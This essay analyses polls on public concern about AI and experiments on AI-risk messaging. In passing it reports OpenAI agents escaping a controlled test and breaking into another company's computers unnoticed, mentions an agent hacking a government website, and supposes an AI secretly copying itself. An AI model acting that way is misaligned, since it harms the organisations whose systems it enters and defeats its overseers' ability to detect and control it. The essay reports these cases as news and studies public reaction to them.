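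According to Axios, the companies work with new models weeks before the public sees them and have early training data on future models months in advance. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by about 30% during a six-week delay. METR's public chart lags further behind because METR publishes horizons only for models that are already public, needs at least a week or two to test each one, and skips some altogether. Meanwhile, many people judge AI by the tools they use at work. Axios describes a typical manager who treats AI mostly as a search engine and a way to write better emails, and doesn't understand the excitement.

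Independent testers can see AI companies' internal evidence only on the companies' terms. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, a leading AI company. Newsroom America summarises the result as a possible doubling of the pace of progress. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster, which is a legitimate worry if rapid progress is the danger. METR added that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust its judgment as well as its access to the evidence.

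## What has moved public concern about AI

Probably few people have seen METR's chart. Pollsters have asked Americans about AI often enough since 2021 to show roughly when they became more worried. The largest increase came between the end of 2022 and the summer of 2023, when ChatGPT was new. In some surveys, though not all, concern rose again between the springs of 2025 and 2026. Both increases came before September 2026, when incidents and warnings filled the news. Those events seem to have changed most poll answers by no more than a few points.

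### The jump in 2023

Every year, Pew Research Center asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, give the share who were more concerned than excited:

| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
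|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2022 | 38% | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| 2023 | 52% | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 51% | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 50% | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 52% | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

Between 2022 and 2023, concern rose by 13 to 16 points in every age group. OpenAI had released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, a couple of weeks before Pew's 2022 survey, so most of the public first encountered it between that survey and the next. In the spring of 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and the heads of several leading AI companies signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Newspapers also reported many chatbot blunders that spring, which may have contributed, but no single incident stands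 out as the cause. With only one survey a year, we can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from the effect of the warnings.

Some of the long-run rise could also come from the wording of the survey questions. In 2021, Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" after explaining what they were (Roser 2026, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*).

After 2023 the overall figure stayed within two points of 50% for three years. This is hard to explain if concern follows either incidents or capabilities, because the number of documented AI incidents rose by 55% in 2025 alone and METR's time horizon was doubling every few months. One possible explanation is that Pew asks only whether concern or excitement is stronger, so someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is terrified now would give the same answer both times.

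Although overall concern stayed flat, from 2023 to 2026 it rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. A cause that particularly affects young people, such as a shortage of entry-level jobs, fits this pattern better than an alarming incident that everyone reads about. Such an incident could worry some age groups more than others, but it is hard to see why it would reassure people aged 50 to 64.

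### Concern rose again before the summer of 2026

Other surveys, unlike Pew's, found a clear increase after 2025. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then returned to 39% in 2026. Among adults under 30 it reached 47%, up from 27% in 2024. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a larger rise on a similar question. The share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026.

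The survey results differ partly because the questions offer different answers. Gallup lets people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% did. Quinnipiac's question has no such option, so people with mixed feelings have to pick a side or decline to answer. In all five surveys that Roser compared, more Americans were negative about AI than positive, but such surveys can still differ on when opinion changed.

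Quinnipiac finished its interviews on 23 March 2026 and Gallup on 11 May, before the Medicare break-in and the September warnings, so neither can explain these increases.

### September 2026

By late September, OpenAI had disclosed that over the summer its agents had broken out of a controlled test and into the computers of another company, and that neither company noticed at first. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) also describes a researcher who left Anthropic that month because he feared that AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic scientist, has put the chance of this happening within a decade at more than 10%. Leaders of the companies building the most advanced AI called for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, according to Associated Press' *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). President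 Trump pushed back, arguing that China would gain an advantage.

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 69% of American respondents said they had followed news about AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight.

September is therefore the best natural test so far of whether dramatic news about AI moves opinion. But the disclosures about the agents came alongside a resignation and warnings from company leaders, so even if concern rose sharply, we couldn't tell whether people were reacting to what the agents had done or to who was worried about it.

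### Whether the polls moved

The same Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August and the highest since the question began in March. The poll had a margin of error of 3 points, but that margin applies to a single reading. A change between two polls has a larger one, because both readings could be off. If the August poll was about the same size, the margin for the change is

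√(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 points

The true change could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of about one point to a rise of about seven. Even if opinion hadn't changed, two such polls would differ by three points or more about one time in six. The record high is also weak evidence. If the polls have been monthly since March, September's is the seventh, and the latest of seven readings would be the highest about one time in seven by chance even if opinion were flat.

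The three-point rise may still be real. It would represent about eight million adults, but Reuters/Ipsos would have needed around 2,550 people in each poll, twice as many as it had, to detect a change that small with the usual confidence. Even if the whole rise was real and came from the news, it would mean a net shift of about 4 in every 100 people who had followed the news. Some people may also have reacted earlier, if they already knew about the escaped agents when they answered in August.

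After the September events, Quinnipiac repeated its question about day-to-day life. In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), released on 30 September, 53% expected more harm than good, compared with 55% in March. The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If September's was similar, the margin for the change is about 4.7 points, so a rise of more than about three points is unlikely. But this question may be a poor measure of fear about AI's wider risks. Someone could read about an agent breaking into a company's computers and become much more afraid for humanity without expecting AI to harm their own daily life.

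YouGov gives the clearest support for a September effect. Its report *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers a poll taken from 18 to 21 September. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed a week of warnings. These reports deserve some weight, but a rise since an earlier poll may not be a reaction to the latest news, and concern was already high. In March, YouGov (2026) found that 47% of Americans expected AI to have mostly or entirely negative effects on society, while 16% expected positive ones. YouGov also recruits its panel from volunteers, which is why Roser left such polls out of his comparison.

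Several other alarming poll results from that month cannot be compared with earlier ones. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In a Politico poll, about two thirds saw at least a moderate chance of advanced AI destroying humanity (Tangermann, 2026, *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI*). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. People might have given the same answers a year earlier, so these results don't show that concern rose in response to the news. In December 2025, 75% of British adults had already told YouGov that they were concerned AI could eventually threaten humanity.

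Comparing polls from different pollsters doesn't show whether what happened in September frightened people, because the result depends on which earlier poll is the baseline. In January 2026, 59% of voters in a Fox News poll thought AI was moving too fast, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In May, YouGov (2026) put the figure among adults at 71%. The AP-NORC poll that the Associated Press published in October put it at 64%, which is five points higher than in January but seven points lower than in May.

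### Worry about jobs

Expectations of job losses have grown more clearly than anything that pollsters measured in September, and no single incident explains them.

| Question | Earlier | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will mean fewer US jobs over 20 years (Pew) | 64% in 2024 | 71% | +7 |
| AI will reduce US jobs over 10 years (Gallup) | 73% in 2025 | 79% | +6 |
| AI will reduce job opportunities (Quinnipiac) | 56% in 2025 | 70% | +14 |
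| Workers concerned that AI may make their job obsolete (Quinnipiac) | 21% in 2025 | 30% | +9 |
| Workers who worry that technology could make their job obsolete (Gallup) | 20% in 2025 | 27% | +7 |

The last row comes from *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026). Pew and Gallup each interviewed more than 3,000 people for their 2026 figures on US jobs, so changes of six or seven points are unlikely to be due to chance. Both of Quinnipiac's changes are well outside its margins of error. The Gallup increase is a little less impressive than it looks, because the figure was 75% before it dipped in 2025.

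This gradual rise in worry is the best evidence against the idea that the public worries only when something dramatic happens. It doesn't show that people respond to trend lines, though, because it could also come from hundreds of small stories, such as a cousin who can't find a first job or a company that has laid off its copywriters, without any one of them becoming national news.

A vivid story about AI can also arise without an incident behind it. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota quoted by the Associated Press, said his main concern was the loss of jobs to AI, including his own. "I can just see a train of self-driving trucks," he said, describing them running up and down the interstate day and night. He also mentioned the film *Terminator*. Nothing had happened to him yet, and he was judging the future by a scene he could picture, much as Tversky and Kahneman expected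 people to do with events too unusual to count. One driver's example doesn't show how common this is.

The gap between the 70% who expect fewer job opportunities and the 30% who are concerned about their own job also suggests that the worry doesn't come mainly from personal experience. The two answers are compatible, because if AI eliminated one job in ten, the job market would be worse but most people would keep their jobs.

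### The labour market, personal use and data centres

A weak labour market could make people warier of AI whether or not AI caused it. In Britain, the Work Foundation's *Public concern over employment and AI is rising* reports that 54% of adults were worried about employment in the summer of 2026, up 13 points in a year, and that 12% of employers had made redundancies. One in three adults, and nearly half of those under 50, thought AI could put their job at risk.

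If this explanation is right, a bad economy could raise concern about AI even while it displaces worry about the climate, because polls on concern about AI partly measure people's fear of losing their jobs.

Using AI seems a less likely cause of the rise in concern, since people who use AI tend to be less worried about it. In YouGov's March poll, 62% of people who had seen AI used but had never used it expected mostly or entirely negative effects on society. Yet Quinnipiac University polls found that the share of Americans who had never used AI tools fell from 33% to 27% between April 2025 and March 2026, while expectations of harm rose by 11 points.

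These facts are consistent if people who dislike AI avoid it, but they suggest that growing use explains little of the change in opinion. Suppose that 60% of non-users and 45% of users are negative, and that non-users who try AI become as likely to be negative as existing users. If 6% of the population started using AI, the negative share would fall by about 0.9 percentage points. Quinnipiac found an increase, so something else must have made users, non-users or both more negative.

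In the same poll, 50% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. Learning about AI may alarm people, or people who are already alarmed may read more about it.

Data centres have made AI a local issue. In March, Americans opposed building one in their community by 65% to 24%, and most opponents gave electricity costs and water use as reasons. In a poll RealClearPolling described in February, 29% were most concerned about higher electricity costs from AI, ahead of blackouts (24%) and lost jobs (21%). Opposition to data centres may explain some of the hostility to AI in general surveys, particularly if people judge a technology by their overall feeling about it. But someone angry about a data centre's noise and a higher electricity bill may have no opinion on whether AI agents could escape human control,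 and a pollster who asks only whether AI does more harm than good can't tell the two worries apart.

Growing pessimism about the country in general probably doesn't explain the rise in concern about AI. AP-NORC (2026) found that the share of Americans who thought the country was heading in the right direction fell from 37% in April 2025 to 28% in April 2026, almost exactly the period in which Quinnipiac's AI figures worsened. But the national mood improved by about 12 points between mid-2024 and June 2025 and then lost nearly all of that gain by July 2026, while Pew's measure of AI concern moved by only a point or two. General pessimism can't explain any September rise either, since the right-direction figure was 26% in both July and September.

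### Whether people notice AI getting better

The public seems to have noticed that AI is improving, but not how much it has improved. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 51% of Americans said AI was developing faster than they had expected, and only 8% said slower.

The public's view of what AI can do has changed much less. Gallup asked in 2023 and again in 2026 whether AI performs various tasks better than people, worse or about as well. The share who said "worse" fell most for driving a car (seven points), financial advice (six) and medical advice (five). If METR's time horizon doubled every seven months, it would grow about 35-fold over three years. The comparison is loose because METR doesn't test driving or medical advice, but it fits the evidence that people underestimate exponential growth. The small declines could also mean that most people judge AI by the free chatbot they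 tried last year.

### Politicians and company leaders

Signals from politicians and other leaders seem to have shaped American opinion on climate change, and there are signs of the same pattern for AI. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that this worry was about equally common on both sides in 2023, at 42% among liberals and 45% among conservatives. By September 2026, it had reached 61% among liberals but stood at 44% among conservatives.

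Incidents alone can't easily explain this, because liberals and conservatives could read about the same ones. Trump's opposition to a slowdown may have led conservatives to see worry about AI as a liberal position. Or liberals may have become more worried because they distrust the people now in charge of regulating AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI.

AI may be starting to divide the parties, though the size of the gap depends on the question. Roser reports that on Pew's measure, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026. The gaps were wider in the September polls. About three quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, and 53% of Democrats but 29% of Republicans told YouGov that its risks were very serious. All three gaps are far smaller than the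 gap between the parties in worry about climate change.

Company leaders may have less influence than politicians. In a Quinnipiac University poll in September, 74% of Americans said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. These leaders' warnings may still persuade people, because a businessman who says his own product is dangerous is more believable than one who praises it. But there is little evidence that such warnings change minds. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reports that nearly six in ten people in Britain agreed with a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. About as many expected AI to destroy more jobs than it creates, so they may have agreed with him because he said what they already thought.

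### AI and climate change in one survey

Every year, Chapman University asks Americans how much they fear each item on a long list, then ranks the items by the share who say they are afraid or very afraid. Because the same people rate every item, the survey avoids some of the problems of comparing separate polls on AI and climate.

In 2026, AI harming the political process ranked third among Americans' fears and AI hurting the economy ranked seventh, the first time any fear of AI had reached the top ten. Both ranked above climate change, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026). But AI replacing people at work and AI harming personal relationships ranked just below climate change, so whether Americans fear AI more depends on which harm they are asked about. The researchers collected the answers in the spring, so these fears, too, came before the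 September news.

The percentages for one AI fear and one climate fear in earlier lists come from Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 10* (2024) and *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025).

| Fear | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI replacing people in the workforce | 46.8% | 49.2% | +2.4 |
| Climate change where I live | 38.4% | 41.5% | +3.1 |

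The two fears rose by similar amounts, which we would not expect if people noticed slow changes in the climate but ignored those in AI. But the comparison covers only one year, and both changes are small enough to be partly due to chance. The climate question is also about the respondent's own area, while the AI question is about the whole workforce, and people often think a danger is worse for others than for themselves.

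Fear rankings are also easy to overinterpret. Tangermann takes the 2026 list to mean that Americans are more scared of AI than of a loved one becoming seriously ill. More people said they were afraid of AI harming politics than of a loved one's illness, but the ranking doesn't measure how strong those fears were. Ashley Wendell Kranjac, a sociologist at Chapman, cautioned that the top ten "doesn't tell the full story" and that many other fears had fallen.

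### What voters had on their minds

Chapman's respondents chose from a list that already mentioned AI, so their answers measure fear rather than salience. The congressional elections of November 2026 are a better guide to salience because voters had to weigh AI against everything else they cared about.

The cost of living seems to have mattered more. In July, *Americans' evaluations of the economy remain negative* (Oliphant, 2026) reported that Americans were concerned about the costs of healthcare, housing, food and energy, and that concern about petrol prices had risen sharply since January. PRRI's *Darkening Mood and Shifting Political Loyalties Ahead of Midterm Elections* (2026) found that opposing Trump's agenda was also a critical issue for 68% of Democrats, and supporting it was for 32% of Republicans. These surveys don't show how many people would have named AI unprompted, but they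 make it unlikely that most of the 73% who were concerned about human survival were voting mainly on that issue.

A voter whose top concern was AI would also have had trouble choosing a party on that basis. The Associated Press found that few Americans thought either party was better at handling the issue.

AI entered the campaign through data centres, which became prominent in several major races. This makes it hard to measure how much AI mattered to voters. An Ohio voter who opposes a candidate because a data centre has raised her electricity bill might tell a pollster that her top issue is energy costs, and the pollster would record her vote as being about prices.

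## Experiments on messages about AI risk

Polls can't separate the effect of an incident from the effects of everything else that happened in the same month. In an experiment, researchers decide at random who reads which message, so they can isolate the message's effect. The closest test of stories against statistics about AI found a very small advantage for stories. Most other studies varied something else, such as the subject of the message, who gave the warning, or how soon the danger would arrive.

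### One victim or the whole problem

The closest test is Ward, Noetel and colleagues' *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, which used pairs of short texts about AI risks such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. In each pair, one text focused on a single victim and the other used statistics to describe the scale of the same problem. The 1,794 participants, from the United States, Britain and Australia, rated their concern about AI risks before and after reading one text.

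Concern rose whichever kind of text people read, so statistics seemed to raise it too. It ended up 0.06 higher after the stories with one victim (p = 0.016, with a plausible range of roughly 0.01 to 0.11), which is a small difference on any usual rating scale. Everyone read something about AI, so there was no comparison group without such a text, and some of the general rise could have come from answering the same questions twice.

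Participants also rated how vivid the text was and how controllable the risk seemed, and Ward and colleagues used these ratings to examine why the stories did better. Vividness accounted for about 0.04 of the stories' 0.06 advantage, and perceived control for almost none. The remaining 0.02 was statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.42), so they concluded that vividness fully explained the advantage. In one caption in their post, they describe the statistical texts as more vivid, but this is probably a slip, because the main text and the coefficients both indicate that the stories were more vivid.

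The explanation is plausible, but the data can't establish it. The researchers assigned the texts at random, but couldn't randomize how vivid each reader found them. A reader might call a story vivid because it frightened her, in which case the concern came first. The part of the effect that vividness doesn't explain is also estimated imprecisely, at 0.02 with a standard error of 0.03, so it could be as large as the whole effect.

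In the experiment that best supports telling stories about AI, the most compelling story was about the victim of a nerve agent that AI had designed. This story was hypothetical and set in the future, while the others came from news reports. It may have been the most compelling because a nerve agent is much more frightening than a deepfake, and anecdotes work best when a threat is severe.

Ward and colleagues drafted the texts with ChatGPT in June 2023, and nobody seems to have published a replication. Since the identifiable victim effect has replicated poorly elsewhere, a single result with a p-value of 0.016 shouldn't carry much weight. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* also doubted that the result applies to existential risks from very advanced AI, because making those scenarios specific seems to backfire.

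### A real incident in place of a warning

The research firm Engagious came closer to testing a real AI incident, partly by luck. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups, in late July and in August, in which conservative and liberal men and women used a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script.

The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Between the two rounds, the full extent of that summer's escape by OpenAI's agents became known. Engagious calls it the Hugging Face incident, after a company that hosts AI models. The second script told that story instead of citing the executives, and Engagious reports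 that it had a "sizable persuasive effect". Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

This suggests that an incident can persuade people who dismiss a warning from a company leader, but the evidence is weak. Engagious gives no figures and didn't assign people at random to the two scripts. For the August script, it also added an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction, and replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with a more popular one, that AI is dehumanising. Either change might have made listeners more receptive to the rest.

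In the first round, participants supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The incident may therefore have made catastrophe seem more plausible, but people might have favoured regulation without it.

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal poll of about 570 Americans in which expert opinion also did badly. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity's extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven arguments, and then estimated it again. The argument from expert opinion was the worst at raising estimates. But as one reader pointed out, the argument cited an expert estimate of around 5%, while participants started with an average of 24% and a median of 11%. Many participants who trusted the experts should therefore have lowered their estimates.

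None of the arguments changed participants' estimates much. In the main round, 20% of participants raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it, and the average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. One of the eleven arguments was a dummy, which said only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. Participants rated it the third most compelling, although it was among the least effective at raising their estimates. Researchers who ask people how compelling a message is may therefore learn little about whether it changes their minds.

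### Warnings with no incident behind them

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested headlines that predict disaster. Such headlines should have no effect if the public responds only to incidents. The three experiments included 10,800 people in total, and the hypotheses were registered in advance. The first and third experiments were in the United States, and the second was split between the United States and Britain.

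Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups would differ in content and not in style. The existential headlines changed people's ratings by the following number of points, where an asterisk marks a result that stayed statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests:

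| What participants rated | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | not asked | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

So headlines without any incident raised the perceived danger by about 0.25 points on a 5-point scale. The effect looks less certain on the 10-point version of the same question, which the June experiment also included. A shift of 0.25 on the 5-point scale corresponds to about 0.56 on the 10-point scale, but the measured effect was only 0.31 and was no longer statistically significant after the correction.

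Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from harms that are already happening, as Weber's finite pool of worry might suggest. They found no consistent sign of this. The biggest change in the table, a fall in the perceived impact of immediate harms, narrowly missed significance in May (adjusted p = 0.051) and didn't reappear in June. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of related research, says the result counts against distraction in individuals, but that extinction warnings could still divert funding or regulators' attention.

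The control group read nothing, which is the experiments' main weakness as evidence of what changes people's concern. The comparison can't fully separate the effect of reading about extinction from the effect of reading several alarming items about AI of any kind. The experiments also measured responses to one set of headlines in one sitting, while real readers see such headlines for years.

Longer texts can also make people view AI more negatively. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave Americans seven or eight pages to read about either chatbot-style language models or recommendation systems. Half of these readers got a version that described the systems in human terms, for example by saying that models "think". This wording made little or no difference to their opinions. Making AI seem more like a character, which may make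 it more vivid, did not make people more worried.

A separate group of 97 people read a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and major harms from AI. Afterwards they viewed AI's impact on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. The Bayes factor for the first change was about 147,000, meaning that the answers were that many times more probable if opinions had changed than if they had not. Even a modest change can produce a very large Bayes factor, because the factor measures the strength of the evidence rather than the size of the change.

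Hou and colleagues used this packet to check that a single reading session could change opinions, so they only compared the group's answers before and after. The result on whether humans might lose control of AI was inconclusive. The change in confidence about safety testing is also hard to interpret, because the questions about it differed between the two surveys. The result on society is more trustworthy, since it rests on a single question. But the results include only people who passed a reading test, so they probably paid closer attention than most people pay to the news.

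The largest shift in any of these studies came from a live event with an unusual audience. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed attendees of a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Soares, a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end.

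Of roughly 180 people who came, 89 answered both surveys. Their mean estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies could develop it largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of them gave the same answer both times. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change because people chose from seven ranges, and the median moved from the range around 50% to the next one up.

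The change depended on how much people already knew:

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | −4 points |

The fall among experts comes from only two people. The rest of the pattern suggests that arguments have the most effect on people who haven't heard them before, which is encouraging for efforts to inform the public without waiting for an incident.

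But the audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title. Before the talk, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. The study had no control group, and some people may have given higher answers because they had just spent an hour with the speaker. Soares also co-wrote the paper evaluating his own talk. I expect a random sample of Americans would react less strongly, but Kestin and Soares have no data on this.

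### Forecasts with a date

None of the messages so far presented a trend. The closest this research comes is a forecast with a date, since forecasters often get such dates by extending a trend line. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) describes an experiment in which Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to a control group or to a message about "transformative AI" causing job losses. The message gave the date as 2026, 2030 or 2060.

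Shorter timelines generally failed to raise concern about job losses, although the earliest date should have worried people most if they cared how fast AI was advancing. Together, the three messages did raise concern, but they had no effect on support for a universal basic income, limits on automation, or money for retraining. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry by itself. The researchers think it may have seemed more credible than claims of imminent disruption.

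This result fits the belief that the public ignores trends, because a warning had some effect while its urgency had none, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Participants got a conclusion without seeing the evidence behind it, so they had little reason to believe the more startling dates. Also, a significant result for 2060 doesn't establish that 2060 worked better than 2026, since two nearly equal effects can fall on either side of the threshold for significance. The experiment doesn't show whether a chart of past progress would make an early date more believable.

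### What people say would make them act

Campaigners test which messages seem most likely to get people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set.

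Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Messages about existential risk did worst overall, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked that theme fourth of six. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that a message's theme matters more than the way the message presents it.

Staff at the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, which all have a stake in the results, wrote the paper. It argues openly for mobilising the public to demand AI regulation, and the results favour the strategy it recommends. That isn't a reason to dismiss the data, but the method limits what anyone can conclude from them. When people have to choose a best and a worst message, some theme must come last, even if every message would have persuaded them. So the ranking is compatible with the finding that headlines about extinction raise perceived risk. People can also call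 an argument compelling without changing their minds, as the AI Impacts poll found.

The experiment also didn't test why messages about extinction did badly. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The problem with the first explanation is that messages about weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, yet they did better.

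One of the weakest messages was also the closest to a story. Its speaker had found AI a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. The message lowered the average for the whole mental health theme. This is evidence against the view that a personal story always helps, but the message was a single sentence, which left little room for a person or a plot.

Even a message that people sincerely call motivating may not lead them to act. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) compared what people said they would do with what they did. In late 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read a made-up political statement that was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced about the economic effects of AI and automation, and a control group read no statement.

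In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene, and the pessimistic statement raised this by 6.7 percentage points. Across the whole sample, almost 43% said they intended to sign a petition, but only about 3% went on to sign one on Change.org, or about one in 14 of those who said they would. The optimistic and balanced statements reduced people's willingness to sign by about 3 points. Battiston and colleagues point out that 3% would still mean 6.8 million signatures if the whole American population behaved the same way, but that assumes everyone would be offered a petition at the end of a survey, as the participants were.

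Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026) pooled experiments on more than 1,000 videos and found that populist messages about AI increased support for Democrats more than other topics did. The experiments measured support for a party, so they can't show whether anyone became more worried about AI. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) calls the report a Democratic Party messaging document. Blue Rose's example script is still relevant because it opens with a projection that AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years and has no individual victim.

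### Stories and facts in legislators' inboxes

Messages can also influence policy by reaching politicians directly. Schiff and Schiff, in *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*, ran a field experiment on more than 7,300 US state legislative offices in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release. Working with an AI think tank, they sent each office one of six emails that included an invitation to a webinar on AI policy.

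The emails varied in whether they offered a story, expert information or just background on the think tank, and in whether they emphasised economic competition or the ethical side of AI. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error. Another, about growing competition between the United States and China, was a story only in a loose sense. The researchers counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked on a link to further material, or registered for or attended the webinar.

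Compared with the background email, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%. The difference between the two was too small to show that either worked better. These increases are relative, so if 5% of offices had responded to the background email, about 6.4% would have responded to the expert information and 6.7% to the stories.

The result counts against the idea that only stories get attention, at least among people whose job includes reading about policy. But the background email linked to the think tank's website, while the others linked to a fact sheet or a story, so some of the increase over the background email may have come from having a more specific link.

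The experiment measured clicks and webinar sign-ups, an early step that may be necessary for a new law but is far from sufficient. A click takes a few seconds, and the person clicking may be a curious assistant. A click also doesn't show what the legislator wants. A legislator who reads about competition with China might decide to regulate AI, or might decide that her state should help companies build it faster. A vote depends on whether there is a bill, and on party leaders, donors and constituents. Schiff and Schiff also found that offices engaged more in states with better-resourced legislatures, which suggests that having staff with time to read mattered as well as the message.

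### The comparison nobody has made

No study has yet shown one group a real AI incident, another group a chart of an AI trend, and measured both groups' concern again after a delay. Ward and colleagues compared stories with statistics about the same harms, but not with a trend. Engagious compared an incident with warnings from executives, and Menon and Zhang varied a date.

A good version of this experiment would keep the two messages as similar as possible in other respects. The same person could present both, at the same length, and link both to the same danger. For example, one group could read about an AI agent that broke into a government website. A second could see how the length of tasks that agents can finish has grown, and why this makes break-ins easier. A third could get both messages, and a fourth could read about something unrelated. The researchers should also measure salience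 by asking an open question about the country's most important problem.

The delay matters because the chart could have as much effect as the incident on the first day but much less on the second, if it fades from memory as fast as statistics about restaurant reviews did. To detect a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation between two groups with 80% power, researchers would need about 1,570 people in each of the four groups to return for the second survey. The total, about 6,280, is smaller than the sample Hoes and Gilardi recruited.

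## When a single AI incident is good evidence

It can be reasonable to react more to an incident than to a chart. One well-documented case of an AI agent breaking into a government website is enough to show that agents can do this. It is very weak evidence about how often they do it, and almost no evidence about whether break-ins are becoming more common.

The break-in shows that agents can hack a government, so anyone who thought they couldn't would be wrong to dismiss it as "only one case". But one case isn't enough to conclude that agents are doing this constantly.

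### How much one report should change a belief

Bayes' rule is a formula for how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. It is easiest to use with odds. A 50% chance is odds of 1 to 1, and a 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. The rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

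Suppose a newspaper reports that an AI system secretly copied itself to another computer, and we want to know whether current systems can do this. If they can, there might be a 60% chance that such a report would have appeared by now. If they can't, there might still be a 2% chance, because reporters misunderstand things and people make things up. The likelihood ratio is 60 / 2, or 30, so even odds become 30 to 1, a probability of about 97%.

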